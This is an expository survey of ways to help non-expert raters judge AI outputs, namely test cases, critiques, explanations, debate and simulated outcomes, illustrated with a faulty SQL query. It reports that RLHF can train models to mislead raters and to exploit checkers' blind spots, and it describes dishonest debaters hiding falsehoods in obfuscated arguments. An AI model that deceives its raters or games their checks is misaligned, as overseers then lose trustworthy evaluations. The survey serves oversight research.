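# Test cases, critiques, explanations and debate as help for non-expert raters of AI work

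## The kinds of help and how their effect on a rater is measured

A rater is a person who judges whether an AI model's output is correct or good. Developers use raters' judgments to compare models and to train them. The best-known training method that does this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score or rank a model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the original model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a human approves of it, and what reward it earns in training. Because the reward is a prediction of human approval, a flaw that raters overlook does not lower it.

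This does little harm as long as raters can tell a good output from a bad one, which is becoming harder. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe outputs that grow longer and more complex with every generation of models, while a human still does the final check. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true from false, RLHF will train a model merely to sound truthful. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

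A non-expert is a rater who could not produce or fully check the output without help. Researchers have tried to help these raters with concrete evidence, such as what a program returns on a small input, and with words, such as a list of alleged errors or a debate between two models.

### One faulty query, six kinds of help

One small example is enough to define all of these. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, discuss the request "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets". A model has to turn it into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from a database. The database has three tables, which *UnifiedSKG* (2022), a work on language models and structured data, lists as student, has_pet and pets. They hold the students' ID numbers and names, the pairings of students with pets, and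 the kind of each pet. Suppose the model writes this:

```sql
SELECT fname FROM student
  JOIN has_pet ON student.stuid = has_pet.stuid
  JOIN pets ON has_pet.petid = pets.petid
  WHERE pettype = 'cat'
INTERSECT
SELECT fname FROM student
  JOIN has_pet ON student.stuid = has_pet.stuid
  JOIN pets ON has_pet.petid = pets.petid
  WHERE pettype = 'dog'
```

The upper half of the query collects the first names of cat owners, the lower half collects the first names of dog owners, and INTERSECT keeps the names that occur in both lists. This is wrong because two students can share a first name. A correct query would intersect the ID numbers and then look up the names. Zhong and colleagues remark that even experts have trouble choosing between the two versions by eye.

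A test case is an input to a program together with the output that the program gives or should give. The following input, with the three tables merged into one for ease of reading, exposes the error:

| Student ID | First name | Last name | Pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Jones | dog |
| 2 | Alice | Smith | cat |

On this table the query returns "Alice". The expected output, meaning what a correct program should return, is an empty list, because neither Alice owns both animals. The table is a counterexample, an input that shows the answer is wrong. To see this, a rater has to understand the request and read two rows, but doesn't need to know SQL. However, somebody has to know or decide the expected output, and somebody has to find a table that exposes the error. If Alice Smith had been called Carol, the faulty query would have returned an empty list, as a correct one would. Zhong and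 colleagues used software to search for databases of at most 30 records on which the candidate queries tended to disagree. The rater then picked the expected output from a list of outputs.

A critique is a text that points out alleged errors in an answer. A critique of the pets query might read: "The query matches students by first name. If one Alice has a cat and a different Alice has a dog, the result will include Alice, although neither of them has both." In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) express the hope that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. How much easier depends on what the rater can look up. In one of their examples, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique objects that the setting is a video game. Any rater can check this by reading the story, which mentions Minecraft. To check the critique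 of the query, a rater has to know enough SQL to see that the query intersects first names. To a rater without that knowledge, a false critique looks just as good, such as "The query will print a name twice if two students of that name each own both animals." This critique is false because INTERSECT removes duplicates.

An explanation describes what an answer does or why it is supposed to be right. The model might give this one: "The first part finds the first names of students who have a cat. The second part finds the first names of students who have a dog. INTERSECT keeps only what appears in both, so the result is the first names of students who have both." Only the last clause is wrong. The rater can follow the explanation without knowing SQL, but has to notice unprompted that a name on both lists may belong to two different students.

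In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, or over whether one answer is right, and the rater, here called the judge, decides. The debater defending the query might say, "The request is for students with both animals. The query finds the names of the cat owners and the names of the dog owners and keeps the overlap, which is what 'both' means." The opposing debater could reply, "The request is about students, but the overlap is between names. Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, so the query wrongly returns Alice." The judge doesn't have to find the flaw, only decide whether the reply defeats the opening argument. Knowing some SQL would still help, though less than with a lone critique, because both debaters describe the query in the same way and disagree only about whether it meets the request.

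Michael and colleagues ran written debates, most of them with human debaters as stand-ins for future AI systems. Each side wrote its opening statement without seeing the other's, and speeches then alternated until the judge chose to stop. The debates also had an information gap, meaning that the debaters could read a source that the judge could not. The source was a short story, and the debaters could reveal brief quotations that the software certified as genuine. The pets example would have an information gap if the debaters could see the database and the judge could not.

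Their comparison condition is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer chosen by coin toss and the judge decides. The judge can question the consultant, but nobody argues the other side. If the consultant is assigned the faulty query, the judge gets the opening speech above and must think of the two Alices unaided. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, where the rater also faces a single source that may be unreliable.

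A simulated outcome is a model's prediction of what would follow from acting on an answer, shown to the rater before rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use this for shopping advice. A chatbot tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the customer buys it, and a model simulates what the customer then discovers, all before the rating is given. For the query, a school might use the list to invite owners of both animals to a talk. The simulation could read: "Two students named Alice received invitations. One replied that she has no cat, the other that she has no dog." The rater needs no technical knowledge, only an understanding of what the invitation was for, but depends on the simulating model. If that model does not account for two students sharing a name, the simulated talk goes as planned. Liang and colleagues accept such errors provided that the advice cannot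 influence the prediction, so that the advising model gains nothing by making the outcome sound better than it would be.

### What experimenters measure

To score a rater, experimenters need to know the ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on each answer, which the rater doesn't know. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests in a public benchmark, which had an average of 34 per problem. For reading questions, they used the verdicts of three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. These reference verdicts can be wrong. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets if at least 90% of the labels were accurate, so some of a rater's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

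Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the ground truth, and taken alone it can mislead. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right. A rater who accepts everything scores 80%, and so does a rater who rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones. The two raters differ in their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers accepted as right, which is 100% for the first and 50% for the second. They also differ in their false negative rate, the share of right answers rejected, which is zero for the first and 12.5% for the second. In practice, a rater's false positive and false negative rates can differ widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also cites a specialised checker that, on a different set of answers, accepted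 only 2.0% of the wrong ones but rejected 39.2% of the right ones.

Help can raise raters' overall accuracy while making them worse at catching errors, and a study that reports only overall accuracy would miss this. Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as factual questions and transcripts of AI agents at work. In one form of help, Google's Gemini split each task into subtasks, filled in the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The accuracy of majority votes among three raters rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with it, but on the items that Gemini got wrong when answering alone, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers did not strictly randomise people to conditions, so the help may not fully account for these differences.

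An experiment on help also needs two baselines, the accuracy of the rater alone and that of the AI alone. Comparing the assisted rater with the first shows whether the help improves the rater's judgments, and comparing with the second shows whether the rater improves on the AI's. If the assisted rater is right less often than the AI alone, a developer who cares only about accuracy could do without the rater. This is a common result. *READY or Not* (2026), a work on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Still, when a rater and an AI are about equally accurate, combining their judgments can improve accuracy if they make different mistakes. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unassisted raters were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's model Sonnet 65.3%, but their mistakes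 differed enough that someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0%.

Time matters because almost any rater does better with more of it. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and Michael and colleagues deducted a little from the judge's score for each extra round of debate. If a form of help doubles the time per answer, raters who use it have to do better than unaided raters given the same extra time to show that the help itself works.

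Experimenters record confidence separately, usually on a five-point scale. They can then check calibration, which is whether people who say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. If answers given with 42% confidence are right 39% of the time, that group's error is three points. Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people who did programming tasks with an AI agent, reports that participants were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

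### Why accepting a wrong answer costs more in training

An accuracy score counts both kinds of error equally, but they affect training differently. A rater who accepts the pets query rewards the model for matching on first names, and the same fault will probably be rewarded again. Rejecting a correct query withholds one reward, but the model can still earn others for correct queries. Outside training, a wrongly accepted answer goes into use, whereas a wrongly rejected one usually only has to be checked again.

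Direct evidence comes mostly from training with automatic checkers in place of people. Random errors by the checker tend to average out, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites work in which training tolerated random error rates of up to 15% with little loss. Test suites that let wrong code pass do so on the same tasks every time, so their errors don't average out. Systematically rejecting correct answers often has milder effects than systematically accepting wrong ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models against a checker that rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task after a delay. But a checker that rejects every answer in one subject gives the model nothing to learn from in that subject.

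None of this evidence proves that false positives are intrinsically more harmful, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says outright that its own results do not establish this. In the experiment on leaky test suites, which used small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, even the models trained on the faulty tests improved. The pattern of the errors seems to matter more than their number, because a model can learn to produce the wrong answers that its raters always let through. Human oversights do follow patterns. Wen and colleagues list earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, verbose or flattering. This is reason enough to report the false positive rate of assisted raters separately.

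### Sandwiching

Help for non-experts is easiest to study where experts can still mark the results. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, and to look for ways to bring the less capable group to the more capable group's judgements. *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces the idea to a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell. In Cotra's standard example, people without medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model, and clinicians examine the result at the end. The non-experts may not consult the clinicians before then, because the experiment simulates working with models that know more than any available expert.

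Bowman and colleagues carried out an early version with two simplifications. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. The sandwiching design requires the model to outscore participants working alone, and the trial showed how easily this condition can fail. In each of two groups of five, one participant working alone outscored the model. In one group, that participant scored 84% on exam questions where the other four averaged 57%. The researchers therefore left both people out of the results, but conceded that excluding them made it harder to observe cases in which help fails.

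*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design. The non-expert is a user without enough software expertise to specify or check a product, and the paper measures success by how close the result comes to what expert supervision would have achieved.

### Who the non-experts are

Studies differ in what their non-experts lack. Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students with no computer science degree and no experience of SQL, who could therefore judge a query only by its results. Wen and colleagues had ten students of computer science or electronic engineering check programs. All knew Python and could write and run their own tests, but they were unfamiliar with each problem and had at most ten minutes to solve it. The judges in the debates run by Michael and colleagues, many of them competitive debaters, lacked only access to the story being debated.

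Non-expert raters also include professionals from neighbouring fields. A cardiologist may be unable to answer a question that spans several specialties but still be sure that one of the options is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such partial verdicts to evaluate and train models where nobody can supply the full answer.

These differences limit how far a result carries over from one study to another. An accountant who has once mixed up two customers of the same name might well spot the problem with the pets query from the explanation alone. A programmer could make up a table with the two Alices in it and run the query. A lay rater can do the same check only if someone else supplies the table, and may have to take the critic's word for a problem that a programmer could use the critique to find.

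## What each kind of help can show in principle

### What passing or failing a test is worth

The table with the two Alices proves that the pets query is wrong, because a correct program must give the right output on every input. Proving the query right with test cases would require testing every possible table.

The value of a passed test depends on how likely a wrong program was to fail it. Suppose a program gives wrong outputs on a fraction *p* of all inputs, and a tester draws *n* inputs at random. The program passes each test with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it is wrong on 5% of inputs, it passes three random tests with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. A tester who wants a 95% chance of catching the fault needs 59 tests. If the program is wrong on one input in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000.

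A rater can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, to calculate how likely a program is to be right after it passes three random tests. Suppose 100 of 200 programs are right, and each of the other 100 fails on 5% of inputs. All 100 right programs pass the three tests, and so do about 86 of the wrong ones. Of the 186 that pass, 100 are right, so the three passes raise the probability that a program is right from 50% to about 54%.

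One well-chosen input can tell the rater much more than a random one. Suppose someone who knows the usual mistakes picks an input on which 80 of the 100 wrong programs fail. Only 20 wrong programs pass alongside the 100 right ones, so the rater can be 83% confident that a program that passes is right. Reaching that confidence with random inputs would take more than 30 passes. Test data with two students named Alice is a good input of this kind, and software can find others by comparing candidate programs. But a pass is evidence only against faults that the input can expose. A query that handles the two Alices correctly may still miss a pet whose kind somebody typed as "Cat".

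The same calculation works for a critic. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Given 100 of each, it flags 80 wrong answers and 30 right ones, so a flagged answer is wrong 73% of the time. It leaves 20 wrong and 70 right answers unflagged, so an unflagged answer is right 78% of the time.

| What the rater learns | Chance that the answer is right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
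| It passed three random tests | 54% |
| It passed 59 random tests | 95% |
| It passed one well-chosen test | 83% |
| It failed a test whose expected output is correct | 0% |
| The critic raised no objection | 78% |
| The critic raised an objection | 27% |

The critic looks worse when most answers are right. If 80 of 100 answers are right, it flags 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 24 of the 80 right ones, so most of its objections are false alarms. A rater who rejects every flagged answer and accepts the rest judges 72 answers correctly, fewer than the 80 that come from accepting everything. But rejecting the flagged answers reduces the number of wrong answers accepted from 20 to 4.

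So far the rater has used only the fact that the critic objected, but the rater can also try to check what the critique says. If every objection to a wrong answer in the 200-answer example names a real fault, a rater who believes 90% of the true objections and 20% of the false ones rejects 72 wrong answers and 6 right ones. Those rejections are correct 92% of the time, up from 73%. A rater who can't follow the critiques and believes half of them at random rejects 40 wrong answers and 15 right ones. These rejections are still correct only 73% of the time, and the rater accepts 60 of the 100 wrong answers.

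### Who knows the expected output

A test also requires a person to decide the expected output. Software engineers call whatever determines that output the test oracle, and they call the difficulty of getting a reliable one the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function correctly returns "false" for 1900, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. A rater who remembers only that every fourth year is a leap year would mark this output as a failure.

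A test case therefore replaces the question "Is this code right?" with "What should happen here?" For the two Alices, anyone who understands the request can answer. Sometimes the lay person is the better authority. Suppose two students named Alice each own both a cat and a dog. The pets query prints the name once, which is right if the user wanted a list of names but wrong if they wanted to count the students. Knowing SQL doesn't help determine which they meant. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes more generally that one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's.

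In other cases hardly anyone can answer. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) gives compilers, simulators and search engines as examples of programs with outputs so complex that engineers often call them "untestable". A tester can still make partial checks, by stating a condition that every correct output must meet or by comparing two related runs. For instance, adding a student without pets should not change the list of students who have both animals. A lay rater can see this without working out the list. Such a check can prove a program wrong, but a wrong program may also pass it, as the pets query does.

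A model can also supply the expected output, but the rater then needs to know what the model based it on. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote test oracles or acted as them, and just over half of these oracles reached their verdicts without a written specification. If the expected output is derived from the existing code, the test will pass despite any bugs already in that code. Agreement among several programs by the same model is also weak evidence, because they may share a mistake. If three drafts of the pets query all match on first names, all three return "Alice". Mughal and Bilal rank these sources by how defensible a verdict based on them would be, not by measured error rates.

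A test is more like a critic when its expected output might be wrong. If the expected output is certain to be right, any program that fails the test is wrong. Suppose instead that the expected output is wrong one time in ten, so that right programs fail 10% of the time, while wrong programs still fail the well-chosen test 80% of the time. If half the programs are right, a program that fails then has an 11% chance of being right.

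### What a judge can learn from one message or many

These calculations take the critic's error rates as given. We can use complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to ask what a judge could learn from the best possible critics and debaters. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power and asked which yes-or-no questions the judge could then settle.

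The judge working alone can settle the problems in P, which are those a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. With one message from a powerful but untrusted helper, the judge can settle the problems in NP, where a "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check, even if it was hard to find. Whether a query is wrong is a question of this kind, because a small table can prove that it is, but whether a query is right on every table generally is not, because no single table can prove that.

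When a second message comes from an opponent who looks for a flaw in the first model's answer, the judge only has to recognise a valid flaw when shown one. If the best possible critic finds nothing that the judge would accept, the answer is right by the judge's own standard. In an appendix to their paper on critiques, Saunders and colleagues match training a model to imitate people to the judge working alone, training on human ratings to one message, and training with a critic to two messages. A third message lets a model criticise the critique, which matters when the critique may be false, like the one claiming that the pets query prints names twice.

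If the number of messages can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues give counting primes as one example. In a small version, a debater claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. The debater must also divide the seven between the two halves of the range, and claims four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The opponent disputes the upper half. The debater now claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and the opponent disputes the two. The debater assigns one to 13 and 14 and one to 15 and 16, and when challenged again has to name 15 as the prime. The judge only has to check a few additions and see that 15 is 3 times 5. A debater who had claimed six primes could have answered every challenge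 truthfully. With about a million numbers, the same procedure takes 20 splits.

Debates about code can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one model submits a large change to a program and a second model reviews it. The reviewer offers a test case, an input on which it claims one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes a single call to a software library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to look up a version number, which doesn't require understanding the rest of the code.

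*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can settle a debate by reading very little of it. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to one step that does not follow. The judge reads the pointer, the disputed value and the two values it was supposed to follow from. For a computation of a million steps, that is 23 bits: 20 for the pointer and three for the values. The paper proves that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This is not an estimate of human working time, because people read sentences rather than bits. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether debates between real language models behave this way.

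### What the argument assumes about people

Unlike the algorithm in the judge's place, people can make mistakes in the step left to them, and Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes only an analogy. One of their worries is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. A debate follows a single line of argument, which may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on how debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 affect such prior beliefs. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few lay people know about. In the basic version of the experiment, judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards,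 which suggests that debate can correct prior beliefs, although many final verdicts were still wrong.

Judges also have to follow the exchange. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long that ends with a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who doesn't know these terms might still see whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but Irving and colleagues doubt that people do this reliably. They also imagine a debate of 100 statements with a judge who can keep only three in mind at a time. The algorithm can work within that limit, but people may make more mistakes. The judge also needs something firm to check at the end, so debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Many conclusions rest on several pieces of weak evidence that do not add up as neatly as counts of primes.

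Debate also depends on the honest debater being able to find the false step in an opponent's argument. Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An honest debater with unlimited computing power can always find the false step, but a real one may fail to.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on debates between people, mostly about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the error. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number set as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but there is no known efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. A dishonest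 debater claims that it has no such factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, and the same difficulty returns each time the dishonest debater splits a range in two.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, since the honest side could explain why factoring is hard. They worry more about a general method in which a debater defends a false answer with many supporting claims, each of which sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand, yet each one alone may survive a challenge. Honest arguments can look much the same. Some in the physics debates ran to 20 or 30 claims before they were half written out, and the judge often had to be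 at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. An expert may have good reason to be confident but be unable to break that reason into steps that a lay person can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same problem for AI, where the version of a computation that a human can judge may be far too long to write out, even if the model's own version is short.

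Critiques have a similar limit because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, a critic may recognise a flaw without being able to explain it. People can see at a glance that a photograph shows a cat, for example, but may struggle to say why it isn't a dog. If the critic can't explain a flaw, the rater won't learn of it, and training on the rater's verdicts will favour answers with flaws of that kind.

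One reply is to have the debaters write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the full argument has to be short enough to write down. For a large piece of software, the debaters would have to document how and why every part works.

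Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, also narrows the dispute to smaller claims but changes the opponent's role. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these claims, marks its estimate as too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. The prover earns points for being right about the estimator's errors, and a person judges the last claim.

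Suppose the prover splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The estimator knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know either, so it can't tell which estimates are too high or too low, and it earns almost no reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover to a small reward in this way, using computation comparable to the prover's.

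Some honest arguments also lose. An honest prover is sure to win only if the argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong, which gives ρ = 4. But in a proof of 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, and an error rate of 1% per step could be enough to make the proof fail. Without stability, the protocol rejects true and false arguments alike. Rejecting a true argument usually does less harm in training than accepting a false one, but the protocol may be of little use for long chains of reasoning.

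The proof needed repair because, according to the July 2026 version, an earlier version had defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by the protocol's designers (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it solved her original examples. She thought the difficulty had always been accepting good arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since anyone can stay safe by rejecting both. Irving conceded in the same discussion that systematic bias in the human judges could defeat the method. A first attempt to train models with the protocol, reported in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), also failed. The prover and estimator settled into uninformative play or exploited weaknesses in the estimates. Guan and Hou blame the training process rather than the models' size, but they used a model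 with only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about what stronger models would do.

### Explanations that let a person check the answer

An explanation has no opponent to test it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Its main example is a maze, where an AI says that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can trace the drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. The path plays the same role as the short proof in NP. Checking it can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because the maze may still have a way through even if the drawn path crosses a wall.

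Whether an explanation helps a rater depends more on the task than on the explanation's form. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia shows where Einstein was born, but highlighted phrases in a film review do not show whether the reviewer liked the film, because the verdict may be in a sentence the model did not highlight. An explanation that accurately describes how the model reached its answer does not help much either. A model can be wrong for reasons that sound sensible or right for reasons that make no sense, and in the second case the rater may reject a correct answer.

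Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether people with an AI's explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. In their judgement, the explanations allowed verification in five cases, and people with explanations did better in all five. They did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after the results were public. An explanation can also raise accuracy without allowing any verification. If the AI is right more often than the person, anything that makes the person agree with it more often will raise accuracy, even though the person will also accept more of the AI's mistakes.

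If Fok and Weld are right, a test case should help a non-expert rater reject a wrong program whenever the rater can tell what the output should be. It should not help with faults that the chosen inputs don't trigger, and it may do harm if the rater treats a few passed tests as proof that the program is correct.

A critique should help when it points to something the rater can check. A rater has to read SQL to use the critique "The query matches on first names", but anyone who can run the query or see its output can use "Try it with two students named Alice". Critiques that include a counterexample should therefore help non-experts most. If a critique gives the rater nothing to check, the rater knows only that the critic reported a problem, and how far to trust that report depends on the critic's error rates.

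The explanation of the pets query in the previous section is likely to be poor help for raters, because it is clear and almost entirely true but doesn't mention shared names. Explanations like this are likely to make raters accept more answers, both right and wrong. They are likely to help more when they contain a quotation or calculation that the rater can check.

Debate should help if it leads to something the judge can settle, such as a certified quotation. It should help much less if it ends with two plausible accounts of a subject the judge doesn't know. A consultant can also offer quotations, but there is no opponent to quote a passage that undermines the consultant's argument. A simulated outcome lets the rater verify that a result would be bad, but not that it would happen.

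## Experiments in which raters judge programs by their outputs

Zhong and colleagues tested whether people who can't read a program can judge it by its outputs. Eleven students who knew no SQL worked through 240 requests from Spider, a public dataset in which database experts had written a query for each request. Each time, the students looked at a small database and picked the output they thought correct, without seeing any query. Software called APEL then inferred from their choices which of several candidate queries was most likely to be right.

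### From 4,000 queries to one question

The candidates came from Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. For each request, the researchers sampled 4,000 queries using 200 prompts, each with different examples of requests paired with expert-written queries. They threw out queries that did not run, grouped those that gave the same outputs on 1,000 random databases, and kept the 16 largest groups. Each group's share of the sample became its starting probability.

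The software then looked for a database that would tell the candidates apart. It scored each database by its expected information gain, which is the uncertainty before the rater answers minus the average uncertainty afterwards. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, H(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*), where the sum runs over the candidate queries *s*. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain and one bit when two are equally likely. For a database *i*, the gain is

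IG(*i*) = H(*p*) − Σ P(*r*) H(*p* given *r*),

where the sum runs over the answers *r* that the rater might give, and P(*r*) is the estimated chance of each answer.

Suppose Codex offers three queries for the pets request. One matches students by first name (50%), one matches them by ID number (30%), and one lists everyone with a cat or dog (20%). On the table with the two Alices, the first and third queries return "Alice" and the second returns an empty list. If we add Bob, who has a cat, the third query returns "Alice, Bob" and all three outputs differ. Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that a rater knows the correct output 70% of the time and otherwise picks an option at random. If "none of the above" is also an option, the table with the two Alices has an expected gain of 0.38 bits, and adding Bob raises it to 0.67. A table without cats or dogs has a gain of zero, because all three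 queries return an empty list.

Large random databases distinguish the candidate queries well but are too large for people to read. The software generated many of them, kept the most informative, and shrank it by deleting 5% of the records at a time. If a deletion made the database less informative, the software tried up to 20 others, and if all of them did the same, it used the one that lost the least information. Of the databases produced along the way, it chose the most informative one with at most 30 records. It ran this procedure three times, took the best result, and removed tables and columns that no candidate query mentioned. The students saw databases with eight records on average.

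An informative database can still be confusing. A purely random search might produce one that places the United States in Asia, or a question about the highest value in an empty column. The software therefore reused values from existing sample databases and avoided repeated names if the sample had none. Avoiding repeated names would rule out the two Alices, so the software relaxed such restrictions when no database that met them could separate the candidates.

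After each answer, the software applied Bayes' rule. It multiplied each candidate's probability by the chance that the rater would have given this answer if that candidate were right:

*p*(*s* given *r*) ∝ *p*(*s*) × P(*r* given that *s*(*i*) is the correct output).

Suppose the rater sees the table with the two Alices and chooses the empty list. There are three options, so under the same assumption the rater picks the correct one with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The ID query gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, the first-name query 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the third query 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Dividing by the total gives 77%, 16% and 6%. If the rater has made a mistake, the right query becomes less probable, but its probability doesn't fall to zero.

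Each student answered up to three questions about a request, and the software stopped early once one candidate had passed 90%. On average, 2.5 students worked on each request. Afterward, the researchers estimated how error-prone each student and subject area was, based on how often the answers agreed with one another and with Codex. They then used these estimates to combine the answers again, which did not require the correct labels.

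### How the students compared with Codex and with experts

The combined answers led to the right query for 75% of requests, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice. The original expert labels were also right 75% of the time by the same standard.

| Difficulty of the request | Codex's first choice | With one student's answers | With all students' answers | Original expert labels | Right query among the 16 candidates |
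|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 75% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 71% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 65% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 49% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 67% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The last column is the upper limit on the students' accuracy, since they could only select from the candidate queries. They gained 16 of the 29 points between Codex's first choice and that limit. They did worst on the extra hard requests, where the selected query was correct 47% of the time, although the candidates included a correct query for 69% of them.

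Individual choices were right 72% of the time, so combining them accounted for much of the accuracy. For the column with one student's answers, the researchers removed every candidate that contradicted a randomly chosen student's answers and took the most probable of the rest. On easy requests, this did slightly worse than ignoring the student. This could happen more often with a stronger model, which would make fewer mistakes for raters to correct.

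Bayes' rule gives some protection against rater errors if the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model gives its favourite query 90% and a rival 10%, and a rater with the error rates used above picks the rival's output. The favourite still has a 53% chance of being right. If a second rater independently picks the rival's output too, the chance falls to 12%.

The students' mistakes had several causes. Some questions required heavy arithmetic, such as averaging eight nine-digit numbers. Others were ambiguous, such as "Count the number of friends Kyle has" when the database contained two students named Kyle. Some students also found the work boring. A set of 30 requests took them one to two hours, and each label took roughly five to ten minutes of student time.

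Zhong and colleagues also simulated a rater who never errs, to see what the databases alone could achieve. When the original Spider labels were taken as correct, Codex scored 72%, and the simulated rater raised this to 91% using small databases with about ten records in total per request. With Spider's own sample databases, which averaged about 33,000 records, the same rater reached only 86%. Keeping the databases small enough to read therefore did not make them less informative than the samples.

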